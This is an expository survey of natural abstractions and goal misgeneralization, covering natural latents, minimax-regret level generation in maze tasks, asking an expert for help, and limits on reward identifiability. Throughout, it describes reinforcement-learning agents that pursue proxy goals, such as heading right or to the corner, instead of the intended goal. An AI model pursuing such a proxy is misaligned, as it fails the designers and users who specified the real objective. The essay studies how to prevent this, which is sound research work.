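The pointers problem would be much easier if a person and an AI, or an agent before and after a discovery, tended to form the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of agents will learn the same abstractions. Its supporters argue that only a little of the information about any system matters far away from it. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature and a few other quantities summarise nearly everything that affects distant things. Such a summary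 should be useful to almost any agent, whatever its goals.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. A latent variable is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions.

- Mediation: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent variable is known.
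- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that when both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation, Alice's $\Lambda^A$ is a function of every $\Lambda^B$ that Bob could use if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is natural. If it is natural, it consists of information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, and all such information has to pass through Bob's latent variable. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent variable, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

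If Alice is the agent before a discovery and Bob is the same agent afterwards, this function is the map from new states to old ones that de Blanc was looking for. The theorem also covers de Blanc's opening example. Temperature is a natural latent variable of a gas in equilibrium, because any moderately large portion of the gas reveals it and distant portions are nearly independent once it is known. An agent whose goal refers to temperature in this sense can keep the goal when it stops believing in classical atoms, provided its old and new theories make the same predictions about those portions.

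The theorem tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the more common side in each. The two results almost always agree, except when the bias is close to one half. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other batch's result, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

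Natural latent variables don't always exist, and the coin in the sealed box can't be one, since nothing outside the box reveals which side is up. The theorem also applies only to situations that the agents' shared predictions cover. In the corridor with a coin at one end, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the contents of the two ends. If the coin can be at either end, its position is natural, because looking at one end is enough to know it. If the coin is always on the right in training, Bob can explain everything with a latent variable that never changes. Alice's variable for the coin is then a function of Bob's only because it never changes either, so it stops being one as soon as someone moves the coin. A few training episodes with the coin on the left would hardly help, because Bob's constant variable would still nearly satisfy mediation.

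### A utility function for every partition

The hypothesis also has to allow for agents that want different things. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), an online post, studies an agent that sees the state of the world $x$ through an information bottleneck. An encoder maps $x$ to one of a limited number of messages, and the agent chooses its action $a$ based only on the message. A deterministic encoder is a state abstraction because it groups together states that produce the same message.

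For any such division into groups $p_1,\dots,p_k$, one can choose $k$ different actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and define

$$U(x,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\in p_i \text{ and } a=a_i \text{ for some } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent with this utility function has to know which group the state is in, and with $k$ messages it can do so only by using exactly this division. Any deterministic partition is therefore the best one for some utility function. Suppose a coin is on the left or right and a lamp is on or off. There are seven ways to divide these four states into two groups. One separates the states by the coin and another by the lamp, but a third puts "left and on" with "right and off", and "left and off" with "right and on". An agent rewarded for knowing which of these last two groups the state is in will prefer that odd grouping to the two obvious ones.

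If all utility functions count equally, the usefulness of information doesn't determine a single set of natural abstractions. *Natural Abstraction* connects this with a theorem of Blackwell's, which implies that one partition is at least as good as another for every utility function only if it makes every distinction the other makes. So when two different partitions have the same number of groups, neither is at least as good as the other for every utility function.

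This refutes the idea that any useful abstraction must be useful to everyone, but the hypothesis is about the actual world. As the post acknowledges, its basic model leaves out distance and causal structure, which supporters of the hypothesis rely on. The model also places no restriction on $U$, so an agent may want a certain action in a certain state for its own sake.

### What would make agents converge

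Convergence is possible when all agents share a world in which actions lead to outcomes, and their utility functions can depend only on those outcomes. In one of the post's examples, the state has two features, one with four possible values and one with five. To bring about any outcome, an agent has to choose an action that matches the current value of either feature. Actions that match the four-valued feature still fail 1 per cent of the time.

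With four messages, every agent should encode the four-valued feature, whatever outcome it wants, because it then succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Encoding the five-valued feature would succeed only 80 per cent of the time, because one value would have no message. With five messages, every agent should switch to the five-valued feature, which works every time. The two features are independent, so the new abstraction retains nothing of the old one. Agents of equal capacity agree perfectly in this world, but an agent that gains capacity discards its old concept. An objective that a designer had stated in terms of the four-valued feature would have no counterpart in the more capable agent's messages.

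In another of the post's examples, all agents agree on the best abstraction with four messages but disagree on the best one with five. Each agent's five-message abstraction only adds distinctions to the shared four-message one, so an objective stated over the original four groups would still apply after an agent switched to five messages. Nobody has proved that realistic environments have this property.

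The need to predict may also lead to convergence. Cifuentes (2026) gives some of the latest formal results in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*. A transducer is a model with hidden states that takes in actions and produces observations, so de Blanc's finite state models are transducers. A transducer's *interface* is the set of probabilities it gives to every sequence of observations after every sequence of actions. Cifuentes asks whether two transducers with nearly the same interface must have nearly the same structure, meaning that an approximate homomorphism connects them.

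| Type of transducer | How it works | Do similar predictions imply similar structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary hidden states with transition probabilities | No, not even approximately for some simple interfaces |
| Minimal linear | States are vectors, and "probabilities" inside the model may be negative | Yes, for interfaces that need only finitely many dimensions |
| Minimal predictive | The state, the action and the observation together fix the next state | Yes, under some further assumptions |

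De Blanc expected two models of the same reality to resemble each other. Cifuentes shows that this can fail for ordinary hidden-state models but holds for minimal linear models whose predictions are close enough. In the linear case, if a model's interface is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of an interface $\mathcal{I}$, the map to the minimal model of $\mathcal{I}$ has error at most $\Gamma_{\mathcal{I}}\,\varepsilon$, where the constant $\Gamma_{\mathcal{I}}$ depends only on $\mathcal{I}$.

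Minimal models leave out everything that makes no difference to predictions. An old utility function can carry over to such a model only if it gives the same expected value to any two beliefs that lead to the same predictions. A preference about the coin in the sealed box does not meet this condition, and some of the human values that Wentworth describes may not either. It is also uncertain whether neural networks contain models of these kinds. Experiments have found some evidence of predictive models, but according to Cifuentes, nobody has yet found linear ones.

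An agent that learns to predict well can still lose distinctions it needs for decisions. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers agents that choose between candidate abstractions by how well each predicts observations. A coarse abstraction that merges two states with different best actions can score higher than the true one under every policy. The paper instead scores abstractions by how well they predict the value of actions. This keeps the distinctions the current objective needs, but the abstraction may then suit only that objective, as happened with the value-predictive abstractions in Lehnert and Littman's grids.

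Human concepts provide mixed evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) doubts its strong form because languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. The hypothesis allows for some of this variation, since people near the equator may never need the concept of snow. It would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if agents with the same needs and evidence still used different abstractions.

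*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes the weaker claim that agents form similar abstractions when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast. The result may also depend on the agents' architecture. One reply is that nearly all agents face pressure to predict well and to save time and memory, so the weaker claim may not differ much from the original.

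The post's best evidence for the difference comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels apples as people do in normal photographs, but a change that people barely notice can make it label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognise, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. The ordinary classifier's concept matched the human one only on the kind of images that occur naturally. An agent that pursues an objective stated in such a concept will search for whatever fits the concept best, which may be very different from anything that occurs naturally.

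## Which training methods make agents keep the distinctions that matter?

A designer can search during training for situations in which the agent's current behaviour loses the most reward, much as an attacker can search for images that fool a classifier. This search can give the agent an incentive to learn a new distinction, while larger replay buffers, added noise and unnormalized advantages can help it keep one it has already learned.

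*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, analyses and tests this idea. A level $\theta$ is one version of the task, such as the corridor with the coin on the left, and the agent can see which level it is in. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a $C$-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than $C$ of the true reward. A fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

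### Average reward and worst-case regret

Reinforcement learning normally looks for the policy with the highest expected return over the training levels, but in practice it finds one that falls short by some small amount $\varepsilon$. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then by Theorem 1 at least one policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true return there.

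The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal in every level, at the expense of the true goal wherever the two conflict. In training it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of the levels.

The alternative is to minimize regret in the worst level:

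$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta),$$

where $G(\pi;\theta)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. An adversary picks the level, and it may pick any level that exists, however rarely that level occurs in training. Theorem 2 states that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

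This follows because the agent can see the level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so in any mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every mixture of levels must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. If the adversary is imperfect but always finds a mixture of levels whose regret is within $\delta$ of the highest, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\delta$.

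### What this requires in the corridor

The corridor has two levels, one for each place of the coin. Consider a policy that ignores the coin and goes right with probability $q$. Its regret is $1-q$ when the coin is on the right and $q$ when it is on the left, so its worst case is

$$\max(q,1-q)\ge\tfrac12.$$

A policy that always goes to the coin has no regret in either level. The table compares three policies when the coin is on the left in 1 per cent of training episodes.

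| Policy | Average loss in training | Regret in the worst level |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.01 | 1 |
| Go right half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the coin | 0 | 0 |

"Always go right" earns almost as much average reward as going to the coin, but it has the highest worst-case regret of the three policies. Any tolerance $\varepsilon$ below 0.5 on worst-case regret rules out every policy that ignores the coin. The agent must go right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when the coin is on the right and at most $\varepsilon$ when it is on the left, so the two probabilities must differ by at least $1-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the difference is at least 0.8, which also rules out policies that respond only weakly to the coin.

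All this assumes that the agent can see the coin. If it can't, the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve is 0.5, which it gets by choosing a direction at random. It would still choose at random in a deployment where the coin was always on the left, even though always going left would collect every coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to such cases by adding this avoidable loss to the bound. They note that a refinement of the minimax rule can deal with the problem.

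The adversary also has to maximize regret rather than minimize the agent's return. Suppose one corridor contains no coin. Every policy earns 0 there, so an adversary that minimizes return can always choose that corridor, which gives every policy the same worst-case return. Regret in the empty corridor is 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret ignores it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against return-minimizing adversaries, the agents didn't become competent in any kind of level.

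### Cheese, dishes and keys

The experiments used mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, modelled on the tasks of Langosco and colleagues. The agent is a mouse.

| Task | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
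| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the dish task, the agent's input shows the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the proxy easier to learn. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1. They compared three training methods, all of which updated the policy with PPO:

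- *Domain randomization* draws levels at random from the fixed training mixture, so it approximates the search for the highest average return.
- *PLR* (prioritized level replay) draws levels from the same mixture, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent only on those.
- *ACCEL* does the same and also edits the levels it has kept, for example by moving a wall or the mouse. In the main experiments, the edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce variants of a distinguishing level already in the collection.

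With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. These agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they were not simply incompetent. In the corner task, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of training, and some methods did so at much lower percentages.

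Researchers can compute the highest possible return in these small mazes exactly. When ACCEL used this figure to estimate regret, it worked well in all three tasks at every positive $\alpha$, even 1 in 100,000. In the corner task, training took 200 million steps, with a new level about every 128 steps. At an $\alpha$ of 1 in 100,000, an agent trained by domain randomization would have met about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million. ACCEL drew about as many distinguishing levels from the mixture, but it could keep them and train the agent on thousands of variants.

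Copying seems to have made the difference. A version of ACCEL whose edits usually turned distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones performed worse. When edits could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL worked even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. Without such edits, no method can find levels that the mixture leaves out, and agents trained at $\alpha=0$ misgeneralized.

Maps of performance by the cheese's position showed that even otherwise reliable agents had blind spots, cheese positions for which they still missed the cheese.

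### When nobody knows the best possible return

Outside small mazes, computing regret requires the optimal policy, which is what training is trying to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested an estimate that needs no such knowledge:

$$\hat{G}(\pi;\theta)=\text{highest return so far in }\theta-\text{average return of }\pi\text{ in }\theta.$$

This estimate can miss goal misgeneralization completely. If the corridor agent has moved right on every attempt with the coin on the left, its highest and average returns there are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 even though the true regret is 1. The adversary then has no incentive to choose that level.

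Keys and chests had a similar problem. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom earns a high return by luck, and the estimate of the highest possible return stays too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. Its greater freedom to edit levels hurt performance further because the estimate guiding the edits was misleading.

More recent work has looked for better signals for choosing training levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in a level. The usual estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability. But learnability has the same weakness for this purpose, since a level that the agent always fails scores 0, just like one it always solves. It is highest at $p=0.5$, so it might help early on, while the agent still sometimes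 finds the coin by accident. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote, nobody had studied learnability in the context of goal misgeneralization.

Finding the right levels also gets harder as environments grow. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that replay methods such as PLR fail in larger environments because they depend on random generation to produce useful levels. It proposes a learned generator that doesn't have to design a whole level in advance, and finds that the generator performs much better than earlier methods in large environments.

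### Asking an expert

If training cannot cover every situation, an agent might recognize an unfamiliar one and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the far right and another, the expert, with coins in random places. At each step in the test levels, the first agent chose its own action unless some measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold, in which case it took the expert's action.

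Some of the measures used the agent's action probabilities, since an agent that is unsure what to do spreads its probability over several actions. Others used an anomaly detector that was trained to recognize familiar observations and took as input either the raw image or the activations of the agent's penultimate layer. The researchers ran each method in 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked for help equally often.

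Every method for deciding when to ask the expert for help did better than no help. But asking at random moments worked clearly better than the measures based on action probabilities, and about as well as the anomaly detector. An agent that relied on its action probabilities mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin, and rarely as it passed the coin. Random requests came throughout the level, so some came while the expert could still redirect the agent.

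An agent that treats states as the same when they differ only in the coin's location passes through familiar abstract states, as in the corridor. Its uncertainty therefore may not rise until it fails to receive the reward.

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The table shows how often each one asked.

| What the helper could see | Coin on the screen | No coin on the screen |
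|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4 per cent | 0 per cent |
| The agent's penultimate layer | 6.1 per cent | 13.4 per cent |

Both did far better than any of the practical methods. The helper with the raw image asked about the coin, while the other asked near ledges, where coins often lay in the test levels, and seemed to ignore the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. This indirectly supports the merged-state explanation, in an agent that never needed to track the coin. It isn't conclusive, because the information could be in an earlier layer or in a form the helper didn't learn to use.

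*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, of 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in advance by simulation, again worked surprisingly well. In 15 environments, helpers trained on the test tasks did better when they could see the raw observation than when they had only the agent's own features and action probabilities. However, this comparison made the CoinRun levels harder instead of moving the coin, so the results are more about competence than about goals.

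Theoretical work on asking for help gives stronger guarantees under stronger assumptions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because a single catastrophe counts as failure. An agent with a 99 per cent chance per round has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 500 rounds. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, an agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

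*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward in an MDP. It assumes "local generalization", roughly that the mentor's action in one situation is a good guide to what to do in similar ones, so its guarantee depends on a suitable measure of similarity. Similarity between raw images would be a poor measure in CoinRun, because two images with the coin in different places differ in only a few pixels but can require different actions.

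### Describing the task in words

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention an attempt to counter goal misgeneralization by giving agents their goals as natural-language descriptions. A reward measures how well the agent did, and a description such as "get the coin" can specify what the reward was for. The hope is that the description will make the intended goal easier to learn than the proxy.

One argument for this compares how much information each medium can carry. If $N$ is the task that the designer has in mind, $E_R$ its expression as a reward and $E_L$ its expression in language, the conjecture is that

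$$H(E_R)<H(E_L)\le H(N),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain something is before one learns it. A reward would then compress the task more than language does, so that more tasks share the same expression.

A better measure than entropy is $H(N\mid E)$, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the agent has the expression. If designers say "get the coin" and "fetch the coin" equally often, the choice of verb adds entropy but gives the agent no information about the task. Language may well do better on this measure too, but only for an agent that understands it. In a corridor where the coin is always on the right, an agent told to "get the coin" in every episode could ignore the words and do just as well. It needs to have learned what "coin" means elsewhere, for instance from tasks with other objects and instructions.

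Evidence from instruction-following agents is mixed. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that follows text or video prompts. After a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes punched the nearest animal instead, as if it had merged cows with other animals. Merging them is useful when no cow is nearby, but harmful when one is. More training data reduced such mistakes. When asked to look up and punch a tree, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while one trained on more data walked to a tree first.

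A language model could also judge the agent's behaviour, as *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes. This addresses a different part of the problem, since it can supply a reward where the designer has not written one. It depends on the language model drawing the same distinctions as the designer in situations that neither may have considered.

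### Matching the agent's distinctions to people's

A more direct approach would train the agent's network to distinguish the situations that people distinguish. For example, the designer could add a second output that predicts the coin's location, and use its errors to update the layers it shares with the policy. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, ordinary training on rich data would already teach the network some of these distinctions.

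In the corridor where the coin is always on the right, this extra output could be "right" for every image, so the designer has to add images with the coin on the left. This is less demanding than minimax training because the agent doesn't have to play those levels or be rewarded on them, but someone has to think of labelling the coin's position and then label the images. Training a reward-predictive abstraction requires no such labels, but the distinctions it keeps still depend on the rewards in its training data.

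An agent's representation can include the coin without its policy using it, as the maze agent with cheese channels showed. There is little direct evidence that matching representations prevents goal misgeneralization.

Readable policies provide a related check. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study in which the policy is a decision tree. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner of a grid and a patch of lava stays in one place, but the test changes both positions. By reading the tree before deployment, a designer can see whether any branch depends on the goal's position. If none does, the policy has merged states with different goal positions. This check works best when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as coordinates, because a tree that branched on single pixels would be much harder to interpret.

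### What more data cannot settle

Some ambiguities remain no matter how much data a designer collects. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask what unlimited data can reveal about a reward function. They treat a data source as a function $f$ from reward functions to observations. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The data source is therefore an abstraction over reward functions, much as $\phi$ is over states.

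Such ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result. When the result is a policy $g(R)$, the condition is

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

Suppose the two objectives are "reach the coin" and "reach the right end", and the coin is always on the right in training. The condition holds if $g$ covers only behaviour in training, but fails if $g$ includes behaviour with the coin on the left.

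Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what several kinds of data leave open.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| The return of every episode possible in training | Shaping terms, and all rewards that no training episode can reach |
| Noisy human comparisons between such episodes | The same, plus a constant added to every return |
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Among other things, most of the reward in states that the expert never visits |
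| Noisy comparisons between clips that may start in any state | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

Shaping means replacing $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. It gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes the bonus back when it leaves. Shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP, so this ambiguity does no damage. The rewards that training cannot reach are the problem. In the corridor, they include every reward with the coin on the left, and a learned reward function can assign any values to them.

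Adding another kind of data from the same corridor would not help, since returns, comparisons of training episodes and demonstrations all fail to rule out those rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity if each reveals something that the other doesn't, and they suggest using data from several MDPs, which here could include a corridor with the coin on the left. Comparisons between clips can also resolve the ambiguity if people see clips that start with the coin on the left. Christiano and colleagues used clips of the agent's own training episodes, which in this case would never start with the coin there.

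A change in the dynamics can make rewards ambiguous even in states that the agent has visited. Suppose that every step succeeds in training but one step in ten fails in deployment, leaving the agent in the middle. If rewards depend on where a step leads, training data can't determine the reward for trying to step right and staying put. A learned reward function could set it to −20. Stepping right towards the coin would then have an expected reward of $0.9-2=-1.1$ instead of 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a broad class of data sources, the expected rewards of a learned function can take any values wherever the dynamics have changed. This ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and action, and not on the next state.

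These theorems concern what the data determine, but an agent may fail to learn even that. For example, Langosco and colleagues' agents collected more keys than they needed, although keys had never earned them a reward.

### Who supplies the situations and the rewards?

The guarantee of Theorem 2 covers only the levels the adversary can choose. If the designer's generator always puts the coin on the right, the corridor has only one level, and "always go right" has a worst-case regret of 0. The list of things a generator can vary is itself an abstraction, and a designer who never thought of moving the coin will have left its position off the list. ACCEL succeeded at $\alpha=0$ because someone had written an edit that moves the cheese.

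Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or which levels distinguish it, but the agent must be able to train in those levels once the adversary has found them. Simulators and learned world models provide a wide range of situations. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the environments and the policies, as opponents in a zero-sum game. A language model might propose changes that a designer would miss, but it isn't guaranteed to propose the one that matters. Predictions of which features an agent will value after a given training history, like Brown and Young's, could also guide the search for such changes.

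If nobody can produce distinguishing levels before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest relying on other assumptions, such as those behind asking for help. But the expert in CoinRun had trained with the correct reward on levels where the coin was in random places, so it stood in for a person who already knows what to do. A person may not know what to do when the situation is new to them as well.

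The reward in these rare situations also has to be correct, and minimax training makes errors in it more harmful. Suppose that in one level in 1,000 a faulty sensor rewards the agent for going to the wrong end. A policy that ignores the fault loses only 0.001 of the specified reward on average, so ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.01 can accept that policy. Minimax training with the same tolerance requires a regret of at most 0.01 in that level too, as measured by the faulty reward, so the agent must go to the wrong end at least 99 per cent of the time. The adversary searches for rare levels where the agent gets less reward than it could, and it finds mistakes in the reward as readily as mistakes in the agent's goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in such levels and encourage safe behaviour there.
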